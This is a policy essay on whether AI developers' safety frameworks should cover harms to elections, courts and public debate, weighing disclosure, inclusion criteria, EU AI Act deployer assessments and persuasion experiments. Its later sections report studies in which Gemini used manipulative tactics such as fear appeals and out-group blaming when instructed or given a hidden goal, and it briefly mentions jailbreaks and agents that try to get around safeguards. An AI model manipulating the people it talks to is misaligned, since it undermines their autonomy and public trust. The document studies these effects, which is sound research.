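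The argument that companies select which risks to address supports requiring them to disclose which risks they considered and why they left some out. The argument based on their access to usage evidence supports requiring them to study societal effects and to share that evidence with bodies that have the other evidence needed to assess those effects.

Consistency is also a reason for disclosure, and it could lead a company to block a release even without a separate threshold for societal harm. If a company decides what to do with a model by weighing benefits against risks, societal harms could change the decision in a close case. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a designated officer would judge whether they did.

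## The case for limiting them to catastrophic harm

Letting two executives weigh societal harms in a close case gives them a great deal of freedom, which defenders of a narrow scope see as the problem with broad commitments. A company can nearly always claim to have kept a promise that names no definite trigger. Much of the case for a narrow scope comes from people who have written or run scaling policies, and it concerns what a company can promise and then deliver, so someone can accept it and still think that damage to courts or elections is serious.

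### Commitments with clear triggers

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the drafting of version 3 of its policy. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), he explains the kind of promise behind the early policies. If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and it delays deployment or development until it does. In his main example, X is the ability to give a malicious person advice that gives them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Y must reliably prevent even a determined user from getting that advice and make it highly unlikely that terrorists obtain the model's weights.

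People who disagree about when such models will arrive can agree on this promise, because it requires little more than testing until they do. It also makes clear what evaluators should look for. In the ideal experiment, novices with basic equipment would try to make a weapon, some with the model's help and some without. Nobody can run that experiment, but researchers can substitute a harmless pathogen, or have a human expert play the part of the model to learn which steps are hardest. Most tests are simpler still and consist of questions that are easier than the real task, so a model that answers them badly is unlikely to be a useful adviser.

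A developer would struggle to write the same kind of promise about trust in elections. The promise would have to take effect when a model gains a particular capability, but trust also depends on politicians, broadcasters and the officials who run the count. The ideal experiment would compare two similar electorates over several elections, with only one having access to the model. The simple tests would not help much, because a model that argues badly could still damage trust by producing forged documents in bulk. For the ministry's flooded consultation, the capability is easy to state, but cheap models can already write the letters. The condition is therefore always met, and the promise becomes a permanent rule about how to run the service, which may be sensible but no longer depends on a capability threshold.

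Weapons risk has turned out to be harder to assess than Karnofsky's example suggests. In February 2026 Anthropic admitted that its pre-set capability levels were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends.

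In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account published the same day, Karnofsky describes a further problem. Under the old policy, if Anthropic had found that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to slow down or pause alone. That would have set the company back greatly and, he thinks, done little for the public. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant capabilities, although he does not think the company made unreasonable calls. He expects it to be easier to be honest in Risk Reports, which describe the level of risk, whatever it is. A safety case, by contrast, starts from the premise that the developer has met a standard.

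Both problems are good reasons not to make a release depend on societal effects. If a laboratory trial cannot settle whether a model helps novices with biology, a survey is unlikely to settle whether the model has damaged trust in elections. A company will also be more tempted to avoid a finding when it has more to lose from it. But the same problems affect thresholds for weapons, and Anthropic responded by loosening the link between crossing a threshold and having to stop. Karnofsky's argument gives little reason to keep societal effects out of Risk Reports, because a report can describe risks without setting a threshold for stopping.

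The existing commitments are narrow in scope but not especially clear, which suggests that a short list of risks does not by itself produce definite triggers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". The scores reflect what companies wrote rather than what they do, and they predate version 3 of Anthropic's policy.

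### Testing the inclusion criteria

Some companies that prefer a narrow scope have set explicit criteria for which risks to include. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five criteria and states that persuasion risks do not meet them, but does not say which one they fail. Stelling and colleagues find the same gap in Meta's framework, which gives criteria for including risks but does not explain how the excluded risks fail to meet them. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's criteria informed its own.

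To test the criteria on one institutional effect, suppose that over several elections, AI-written rumours, forged recordings of officials and contradictory chatbot answers lead a large share of a country's voters to stop believing the results, even when the votes are counted honestly.

| Criterion | What it requires | Loss of trust in elections |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal path from frontier AI to severe harm | Passes: a disputed result could lead to mass violence |
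| Measurable (OpenAI only) | Tests of a model's capabilities that closely track the potential for the harm | Fails at present |
| Severe (OpenAI) or catastrophic (Meta) | For OpenAI, death or grave injury to thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Fails by itself; passes if violence or economic collapse follows |
| Net new | For OpenAI, an outcome that existing tools, such as those of 2021, could not produce at that scale, at that cost or in those hands | Depends on how the outcome is described |
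| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that no feasible measure can repair | Not instantaneous; may be irremediable |

Pollsters can measure trust, but the *measurability* criterion requires a test of the model, and a persuasion test like OpenAI's earlier ones reveals little about whether a country will accept an election result. This is a fair reason to keep effects on trust out of a rule for releasing models, but it does not explain why persuasion is missing from OpenAI's "Research Categories". OpenAI created these in the same revision for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria, and it commits to improving its measurements of them and sharing summaries of its findings where feasible. It moved nuclear and radiological risks there, partly because nobody can study them fully without classified information. OpenAI still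 studies persuasion, but not under that commitment.

The *severity* criterion measures harm in deaths and dollars. This common scale lets a company compare a pandemic with a cyberattack, and it leaves executives less room to favour the risks they find convenient. But it excludes loss of trust in itself, as well as purely political losses.

Whether damage to trust in elections counts as *net new* depends on how it is described. Politicians and propagandists were causing such damage long before 2021, so the damage alone does not qualify. One person running a tailored disinformation campaign in every constituency for a few hundred dollars might well qualify. OpenAI allows this kind of description for weapons. Its threshold is about novices gaining the ability to make known biological weapons, even though states have made them before. If applied consistently, the criterion would not rule out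 every effect on elections.

The remaining requirement is that harm be *instantaneous or irremediable*. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi finds no other technical explanation for the removal of persuasion. He partly defends the requirement because a company has less need to prepare for a harm that people can deal with after it starts. But he objects that a persuasive enough system could convince people not to undo the harm. For example, voters ordinarily correct a bad decision at the next election, but that remedy is weaker if many of them no longer accept the result.

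According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the criteria identify capabilities that the company should prioritize preparing for in advance. On this reading, they are partly about timing, and a harm that develops over years can be left to monitoring after release. This justifies leaving effects on trust in elections out of pre-release tests, provided that somebody measures them and can act on the results, though the criteria do not ensure that anyone does.

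They also work only for dangers that have already been identified. thezvi objects that OpenAI's framework applies only to specific, named and measurable threats. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the 12 companies had committed to a process for identifying new kinds of risk, and all scored 10% or less on this point. A short list of risks is easier to defend when someone regularly checks what it omits.

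### What "safety" means

Another defence of the short list appeals to the meaning of "safety". Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that the word has undergone "concept creep", the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the gradual widening of ideas about harm. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant intentional, repeated aggression by children against those with less power. It later expanded *vertically*, to milder cases such as single or unintended acts, and *horizontally*, to new settings such as adult workplaces and online messages.

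Fearnley and Habli start from a common definition in safety engineering, already used in international standards, that a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. AI safety has since expanded vertically to cover emotional wellbeing, and horizontally to cover systemic injustice, in which they include the erosion of democratic processes. A requirement to study courts and elections would fit the horizontal expansion.

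But they also classify existential risk as horizontal creep, so the paper is awkward support for the companies' present lists. This classification is more convincing for one part of existential risk, the loss of human agency, than for extinction, which would plainly harm human health. A defender of the traditional meaning could include loss of control on the list because of the deaths it might cause. The same reasoning would also include a collapse of institutions that ended in war.

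Fearnley and Habli take no position on whether widening the concept of safety is good or bad overall. They report complaints that it overloads the field and makes the concept vague. The philosopher John Tasioulas objected that the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared the trend to making the US workplace safety agency responsible for preventing discrimination. Mixing safety with other goals can also hide trade-offs. But a wider concept can lead to a fuller assessment of risks, and it forces safety case writers to state which harms they cover, why those harms matter, and for whom the remaining risk is acceptable.

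Habli also led the work on the BIG argument, which puts claims about justice and autonomy at the top of a safety case. The two papers are compatible because the BIG argument gives fairness and the other values their own claims, rather than treating fairness as a kind of safety, and weighs them against physical safety, which keeps the trade-offs visible. Some tension remains because the whole structure is still called a safety case, so a reader could take a favourable overall verdict to mean that nobody will get hurt. A developer could reduce that risk by reporting its findings on institutions separately, with their own heading and conclusion.

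### Staff, attention and political support

OpenAI says its high bar for severity is meant to ensure that the worst risks receive attention in proportion to their size. The concern is that specialists, executives and outside reviewers have limited time, and each new subject leaves them less for pandemics and cyberattacks.

The best available evidence is Karnofsky's testimony. He credits Anthropic's policy with getting many departments to cooperate on defences against jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions) for certain dangerous uses, but he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. He also worries that a policy focused on preventing the theft of model weights led Anthropic to underinvest in ordinary security. He warns that demanding requirements can divert safety-minded staff to compliance work and encourage people to satisfy the letter of a rule they consider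 unreasonable.

This is first-hand evidence that a written requirement draws effort, plausibly from other work. But Karnofsky's examples involve measures against catastrophic risk competing with each other. They do not show that a study of courts would weaken work on pathogens, and he gives no figures for staff time or missed dangers.

Comparisons between companies do not settle whether covering fewer risks makes commitments stricter. Google DeepMind's framework was the only one to cover all four kinds of risk that Stelling and colleagues recommended, including harmful manipulation, and it scored 20% overall, against 34% for Anthropic and 33% for OpenAI. Stelling and colleagues attribute the low score largely to discretionary wording, so it is weak evidence that a broader scope dilutes a framework. OpenAI's commitments did not clearly become stricter when it removed persuasion from its list.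 The revised framework gave AI self-improvement its own category, but Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticized it for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, meaning models given further training for a particular purpose (Fortune, 2025).

Dilution is therefore a reasonable concern, but nobody has yet shown that the effect would be large. Its size would depend on who did the extra work. A sociologist who studies courts would not replace a biologist in the laboratory, but both need funding, and the same few executives may have to read both reports. Their time is probably the scarcer resource, and a release condition would take up much more of it than a study would.

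Political support is limited too. In 2024, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* called for rules that were as "surgical" as possible. It warned that one of the worst things that could happen to the cause of preventing catastrophes would be for people to associate it with burdensome or illogical rules. Anthropic said it was addressing nearer-term harms through other programmes, including its election integrity work. Karnofsky also fears a backlash against safety in general if policies impose large burdens for small benefits.

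Neither gives an example of a requirement to study societal effects causing such a backlash. A narrow scope has not reliably won support either. When Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, it reported that governments had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that safety had gained little traction at the federal level in the United States. California's law is narrow, which may have helped it pass, but that law and the company policies have not produced the federal action Anthropic wanted.

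### Effects that no single company controls

A developer can filter its own model's answers about pathogens, but it has much less power over effects that arise from many companies' products at once. Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues (2026) use this distinction in *ASTRA*, a risk framework for public AI systems in India. They count a risk as an AI safety risk if releasing a new version of the system could conceivably mitigate it. They exclude broader societal risks, such as labour market disruption and declining mental skills, calling them ill-defined and impossible to solve by technical changes alone. They still rank some of these risks among the gravest threats AI poses.

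Their test separates effects that a list of "societal risks" would group together. A slant in one assistant's answers about tax plans would count because a new version could remove it, but a country's lost trust in its elections would not, since no new version of any one model could restore it.

OpenAI similarly says that many of the challenges of persuasion need solutions at a systemic or societal level. It points to its work on a standard for recording where digital content came from, and to its support for state legislation on this. Such records are much more useful when other developers and online platforms adopt them too. Holding back a model would often achieve less than these measures. Karnofsky believes that some companies close to the frontier would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. The effect on public debate would then come from their models instead.

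However, protection against weapons also depends on other companies, and OpenAI's framework accounts for competitors while still covering weapons. It allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable protection, but only if the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must also announce the change and remain more protective than that developer.

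The cases still differ, because a working filter stops every attack that would have relied on that model, whereas correcting one assistant among many may barely change public debate. This difference shrinks as the market becomes more concentrated. If most voters who consult an assistant use the same one, its developer alone can remove most of the slant.

### Who decides what healthy debate looks like

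The most basic difficulty with making a model's release depend on its effects on public discourse is that someone would have to decide what healthy discourse is, and better measurement would not settle that. OpenAI includes coordinated campaigns "to manipulate public opinion" in its definition of harmful manipulation. An ordinary election campaign is also a coordinated attempt to change public opinion, so whoever applies the definition must distinguish persuasion from manipulation, and political opponents often disagree about where that line is.

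Trust is not a neutral standard either. Suppose officials rig an election, and a model helps journalists find irregularities in the published counts. Trust falls, as it should, but a rule that treated every fall in trust as harm would penalise the model for helping to expose the fraud. To avoid this, the assessor would have to decide how much trust the institution deserved.

A company making that decision would have its own interests in elections, including who will regulate and tax it. A government would have an even more direct interest, because it could call criticism of itself damage to institutions and hold back a model that made such criticism easier to produce. US courts have also objected to some laws that compel companies to assess or report on speech.

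Supporters of a wider scope can answer that developers already make political judgements. OpenAI prohibits the use of its products to manipulate political views, and any chatbot that explains a tax plan reflects somebody's idea of a fair explanation. Leaving discourse out of the safety policy keeps those judgements in place and makes them harder to examine. This is a good argument for disclosure but a weaker one for a release condition, because wrongly withholding a model also deprives people who wanted it for medicine or programming, whereas a bad rule about political answers affects only those answers.

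Narrower standards avoid some of the problem. A developer can check whether its model gives voters the wrong polling date, impersonates election officials or helps one person pose as thousands, without deciding which opinions deserve to win. These standards would cover the ministry's letters if a few campaigners sent them under invented names. They would not cover thousands of real people who each asked for help with one letter, or a slight slant in what an assistant says about the parties. To address the slant, a developer could publish samples of its assistant's descriptions of each party's plans, so that people who disagree about fairness could at least argue from the same evidence.

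## The case for a separate duty or other assessors

Some researchers and companies accept that somebody should study how AI affects institutions, but they would keep this work out of the safety case or give it to someone other than the developer. Their main reason is that the effects depend on how and where people use a model. Outsiders would have a similar role if a developer published samples of its assistant's political answers, since they would judge whether the answers were fair.

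### Safety depends on the setting

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that most safety questions can't be answered without specifying the context of use. In one of their examples, a phishing email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment. The malicious part is in the attachment, which the model has no access to. To reliably stop its model from writing such emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing emails at all.

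A filter against false statements has a similar weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on social media in which true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false content did. A campaigner could ask a model for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading context later.

The same model can also help one institution and harm another. Suppose tenants who cannot afford lawyers use a chatbot to write their complaints to a housing tribunal. The tribunal decides each claim on its evidence, so clearer writing helps the judges understand claims they would once have struggled to follow. In the ministry's consultation, equally clear letters from the same chatbot make it harder to tell how many people care about the regulation. The ministry had partly relied on the effort of writing as a sign of conviction, and the chatbot removes that effort.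 A test before release would find the same writing skill in both cases. Even the tribunal could end up worse off if claims tripled and the number of judges stayed the same.

Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with misuse, and they allow exceptions. They say developers should train models to refuse requests for content that is harmful however it is used, such as child sexual abuse material. They also say it makes sense to study models to understand the harm from relying on flawed advice, and they mention an investigation in which most models often answered questions about elections incorrectly. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), objects to blanket statements in either direction. It argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or setting, and that choosing between them takes careful judgement.

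On this view, the ministry's letters and the assistants' slant need different treatment. The letters do damage only because of how a consultation uses them. A developer can look for a slant in answers about tax plans before release, because it is present in the model's output. Its effect on an election, though, depends on how many voters ask.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that developers have an incentive not to look for harms that they can't prevent by changing the model. If testers find that a model produces dangerous text, the developer can train it to refuse and avoid bad publicity. When the harm is one that no change to the model would prevent, the developer has to admit that it is knowingly releasing a model that people can use that way. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want third parties to lead the testing and treat the results as an early warning. For example, testers might build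 a bot that can argue persuasively about politics over a long period, so that social media platforms can prepare to detect such accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor add that outsiders need scrutiny too, because until shortly before they wrote, a few funders had paid for much of the evidence on biological risk.

### OpenAI's preference for monitoring

OpenAI also prefers to handle many manipulation risks through monitoring and other "system level mitigations". Its Frontier Governance Framework gives little reason for this except that the subject is new, but the argument from context supports it. An influence operation consists of accounts, targets and timing as well as text, and a test of the model reveals only the text. Narayanan and Kapoor add that investigating an account afterwards is easier than judging each request as it arrives. An investigator can read hundreds of requests together and compare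 them with a campaign that has already appeared online.

Monitoring for misuse would miss much of what a study of public debate would need to find. OpenAI's monitoring tools, which include automated detection, human review and investigations, suit campaigns that have an organiser. They may detect a few lobbyists generating 10,000 letters from the pattern of their requests, but no account looks suspicious when 10,000 people each ask for one letter. Nor do these tools suit finding a slant in the model's own answers, since nobody is misusing the model in that case.

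OpenAI's framework offers a way to connect monitoring with decisions about deployment. When the company accepts a model's remaining risks, it records its justification, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. The framework's entry on manipulation includes no such condition, but the company could name one, such as the repeated discovery of large influence networks that its safeguards had missed.

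### Assessment by deployers

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires certain deployers (organisations that use an AI system in their work) to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The duty covers public bodies and private providers of public services for most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including some in education, public benefits and the courts. It also covers any deployer that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price their life or health insurance.

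If a court bought a tool that applies the law to the facts of a case, and the supplier had built it on another company's general-purpose model, the work would be divided as follows.

| Who | What the Act requires |
|---|---|
| Developer of the general-purpose model | Give the supplier documentation on the model's capabilities and limits |
| Supplier of the tool | Give the court instructions for use, including known risks to fundamental rights |
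| Court | Assess the effects of its own use, notify the authority of the results and update the assessment when circumstances change |
| Market surveillance authority | Receive the results; investigate and order corrections if the tool presents a risk |
| European AI Office | Provide a template questionnaire for the assessment |

The court must describe how it will use the tool, for how long and how often. It must identify the groups of people the tool is likely to affect and the specific risks of harm to them. It must also explain how staff will oversee the tool and what the court will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It may reuse an earlier assessment in similar cases.

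These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this group of systems (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Article 27 requires both a study and disclosure of its results to an authority. It sets no standard that the findings must meet before the court can use the tool. Under a separate provision, however, a deployer must suspend a high-risk system if it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

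The assessment suits the court because it concerns an actual use in a particular place. But it protects the people affected by the tool more than the institution. It would cover a litigant's right to a fair hearing but might not cover the junior lawyers' loss of practice. It would not help the ministry at all, because the ministry receives the letters but does not deploy the chatbot, and the campaigners who use it are not public bodies.

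Deployers may also be poorly equipped for the task. The British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), complains that technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are not best placed to identify risks. Each deployer sees only its own use of a model. If 200 courts used the same model and each noticed one odd ruling, none would have much reason for alarm, but someone who read all 200 rulings might find the same mistake in every one.

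### Assessment by public bodies

A public body could collect those rulings and look for the pattern. It could also set the limits that companies now set for themselves. The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) argues that the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. The first of the ten gaps it finds in British safeguards is that acceptable harms and risk thresholds are undefined.

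According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee wants ministers to set the limits, the government's AI Security Institute to supply technical evidence, and a new regulator to enforce the rules. Developers had assured the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but they apply different thresholds and judge their own compliance. The committee wants the public to know who sets the limits, on what evidence, and how to challenge them.

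None of the ten gaps specifically concerns institutions or public debate, so the report supports public control over limits more clearly than it supports studies of courts or elections. Separating evidence-gathering from enforcement would reduce ministers' conflict of interest over political debate, but they would still write the standard. An electoral commission could assess effects on voting more credibly, and a judicial body could assess effects on courts. This arrangement would resemble Kasirzadeh's network of monitors for separate sectors.

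The British government has so far asked for less than the committee wants. At the end of November 2026, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* called for an international agreement that would let independent experts check how developers manage risks. It offered companies the AI Security Institute's help with evaluations but did not announce a power to require evaluations.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed dividing the work differently in July 2026. Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI* describes his plan for an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, overseen by the federal government and funded largely by industry. Developers would submit their most capable models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. The body would test for cyber and biological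 threats and for agents that try to get around safeguards. Hassabis leaves questions about new economic models and human purpose for society to discuss, since he does not think technologists alone should answer them.

The division makes sense for timing. Thirty days may be enough to learn whether a model can break into a computer, but not whether judges who use it are losing their skills. However, many institutional effects fit neither half of the plan. The technical tests do not cover the flooded consultation, and it is too specific for a national debate about human purpose. Deliberation also needs evidence, and tests for hacking and pathogens would not provide any about consultations.

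### Assessment by independent researchers

Independent researchers could supply that evidence if developers gave them the necessary data. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024), a response to the first draft of the EU's code of practice, proposes that someone other than the developers, such as the AI Office's scientific panel, direct research into risks. Developers would supply timely, reliable information and apply the findings to their own products. Hugging Face argues that this would bring in wider expertise, reduce conflicts of interest and avoid duplicated work.

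Hugging Face hosts other people's models and openly wants lighter burdens on small developers, so it has an interest in having others do this work, but it does not argue for less study. It considers manipulation too dependent on context to evaluate in a model alone, and complains that the draft nearly ignored unintentional harm from careless commercial deployment. One of its examples is a system sold as able to summarise someone's history well enough to decide their unemployment benefits.

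In the ministry's case, officials could give the letters to researchers, who would ask several developers to compare them with their models' stored output. Each developer would report only the number of matches, so the ministry would learn roughly how many letters came from each model without developers having to identify the people who requested them.

The estimate would be too low if people had rewritten the drafts, if developers had deleted their records, or if some of the letters came from models running on private computers. Privacy also limits the method, because a letter to a ministry can reveal its writer's politics, and a developer that kept every conversation in case a researcher needed it would create a new privacy risk. If access is voluntary, a company can refuse the studies most likely to embarrass it. A legal right of access, like the one the EU's Digital Services Act already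 provides for some research on large online platforms, would prevent this.

### Studies without a link to release

The main objection to a separate duty is that the study might not change anything. Researchers might show that a chatbot had flooded dozens of consultations, and its developer could go on selling it unchanged. Technical tests can have this weakness too. thezvi's *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who is disappointed that the standards body Hassabis proposes would look for dangerous models "with no plan for what to do" about them. Hassabis does suggest that companies could coordinate a slowdown if the body found major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*.

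Defenders of a separate duty can reply that someone other than the developer is often better placed to act. The ministry could ask people to confirm their identity, or stop treating the number of letters as evidence of public support. Either change would work against every chatbot, including those running on private computers. Narayanan and Kapoor favour defences of this kind, and point out that email scanners catch phishing whether a person or a model wrote it. They concede that such defences impose a great cost on the rest of society. They say developers have a moral duty to bear some of that cost, but that the law has no way to make them. Industry funding, which Hassabis proposes for his standards body, could cover part of it.

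This reply does not work for the slanted assistants. Voters cannot correct a slant they have not noticed, and only the developer can remove it from the model. The duty therefore needs a regulator with power over developers. The Commons committee proposes a regulator that could suspend a service whose risks the company cannot control. The committee would also require a new assessment after a material change in a system's use, even if the system had stayed the same. The EU's AI Act already allows the Commission to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

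A simpler answer to the objection that deployers lack the developer's data is to require the developer to share it. This concedes a lot, because a duty proposed as an alternative to regulating the developer would then depend on the developer's cooperation. Sharing data is still a narrower obligation than writing a safety case. The developer would have to keep suitable records and answer questions about them, but others would decide what to ask and how to interpret the answers.

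Once a regulator can withdraw a model because of such findings, this position comes close to making societal effects a condition of release. The two approaches still differ in what happens while the evidence is uncertain. Under a safety case, the developer cannot release the model until it has justified doing so, whereas under a separate duty the model stays in use until somebody shows that it does enough harm to justify withdrawal. For effects that take years to measure, this default may matter more than the standard of proof, because by the time the evidence is strong, courts and schools may rely on the model so heavily that withdrawing it would itself cause harm.

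Someone who wants Anthropic's scaling policy to cover only catastrophic risks can also want a law that requires courts to assess their software and gives researchers access to usage data. The two views conflict only if that person thinks nobody should have to study societal and institutional effects.

A separate duty is weakest for models whose weights the developer publishes. The developer cannot monitor copies on other people's computers, and a regulator cannot reliably recall them. The Commons committee lists weak safeguards for irreversible releases among the ten gaps it identifies. An assessor who waits for evidence from use may find the harm only when it is too late to withdraw the model, so any study meant to influence the release has to be done beforehand.

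## Whether developers can measure these effects

A study done before release can cover only what researchers can observe before the public has the model. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger et al., 2023) divides safety evaluation into three levels. Capability evaluation tests what a system produces, human interaction evaluation examines what happens when people use it, and systemic impact evaluation examines effects on the surrounding institutions and society, including those that appear only at scale. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on language technology, gives political polarisation and changes in trust in public media as examples of such effects.

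In the ministry's consultation, the capability question is whether the model can write 500 letters that look unrelated. A developer could test that in an afternoon. The interaction question is whether people send letters they would not otherwise have written, and whether those letters reflect the senders' views. Answering it requires volunteers and would probably take some weeks. The systemic question is whether officials can still tell how many people hold a view, which is very hard to observe until the letters arrive.

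### What a model can do

Developers can run some tests without volunteers. To check an assistant's explanations of tax plans for slant, for example, a developer can word the request thousands of ways and record which facts the answers mention about each party.

Manipulation is harder to test this way. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) checked Google's Gemini 3 Pro for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and blaming an out-group. A second language model marked the tactics in transcripts of conversations about public policy. When instructed to use such tactics, Gemini used at least one in 30.3% of its replies. When given a hidden goal but instructed not to deceive anyone, it used at least one in 8.8%.

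Those transcripts came from conversations with real people. With simulated users, which cost much less, the figures rose to 64.5% and 22.3%. The researchers think this is mainly because real and simulated people behave differently in conversation. A developer that relied on simulated users could therefore overestimate, by a factor of two or more, how often its model manipulates people.

Counting manipulative tactics is also a poor way to tell whether they work. Models used these tactics more than three times as often when instructed to manipulate, but the instruction often made no detectable difference to how many people changed their minds. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to be less successful, while those that blamed an out-group tended to be more successful. These correlations are exploratory, and the researchers did not correct them for multiple comparisons. They still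 consider the count worth having because they think manipulation wrongs a person even when it fails.

### What a model does to the people who talk to it

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India to find out whether Gemini changed people's minds. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between two investment funds, or chose between two invented food supplements. About a third of them then read cards that favoured one side. The others talked to Gemini for at least five exchanges, and the researchers told Gemini to manipulate half of them. Afterwards everyone gave an opinion again and had a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

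The table gives odds ratios comparing Gemini with the cards, where 1 means that the model did no better than the cards. In each cell, the first figure is for the model with instructions to manipulate and the second is for the model without them. Bold marks a statistically significant difference from the cards. In the policy experiments, for example, 46% of the people who began on the other side switched after talking to the model without these instructions, compared with 31% of those who read the cards, an odds ratio of 1.83.

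| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides | **2.10** / **1.83** | **3.44** / **3.05** | **1.42** / 0.79 |
| Moved further towards their original side | **1.46** / **1.39** | **4.76** / **3.53** | 1.04 / **0.73** |
| Signed a petition or asked for expert advice | **1.34** / **1.25** | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Gave up or staked money | 1.25 / 1.25 | **1.52** / **1.38** | 1.16 / 1.02 |

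A developer that tested only health advice would have thought the model nearly harmless and missed the alarming results for investment advice. Part of the difference comes from the comparison group, who read cards instead of talking to the model. The health cards, which looked like reviews from a focus group, changed more minds than the cards on other subjects, so the low ratios for health may reflect persuasive cards as much as an unpersuasive model. The results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two. But that comparison pools people who talked to Gemini with people who read cards, so it does not show in which countries the model itself had more influence.

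The researchers took all their measurements in a single session, so it is unknown whether the effects last. King (2026) announced the results for Google DeepMind in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*. She presents the method as a way to measure manipulation "in the real world", but warns that behaviour in a controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. Google bases its tests for harmful manipulation on this method and has an exploratory threshold for that risk.

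The largest experiments on political persuasion do include a follow-up. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about political issues from a list of 707. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. The most persuasive unmodified model, OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinion by almost 12 points on average. The researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again a month later and found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained.

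The same year, Lin and co-authors published experiments in *Nature* with voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to Akbulut and colleagues, Lin's team found that AI models persuaded voters effectively by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

An average shift of 12 points is hard to judge without knowing what a skilled person could achieve. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. Relative to a control group that chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, ordinary online workers moved opinion by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3. The AI models moved it by about 13. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.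 Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average gift by 21p, compared with 7p for talking to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity.

The advantage depended on how the AI delivered its arguments. When the researchers limited the models to replies of about 50 words, sent after a minute and a half, the models did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point about context, because a developer could weaken the effect by changing the chat interface without changing the model.

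Most of the effect faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again. The AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect of the human persuaders. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. The researchers preregistered the main experiments but not this follow-up, so its figures need somewhat more caution.

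Developers would save a lot of time if they could predict shifts in opinion by testing the model alone. Counting factual claims comes close to doing this. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinion moved. For short-term persuasion, such a count might meet OpenAI's measurability criterion.

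A test of persuasiveness would not distinguish a good explanation from a misleading one. Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equally large shifts in opinion, and participants' suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false. In the 2025 experiments, the March version of GPT-4o was most persuasive when told to provide plenty of information, but only 62% of its claims were accurate under that instruction, compared with 78% under others. Developers can also check accuracy before release, and it may matter more than persuasiveness for public debate.

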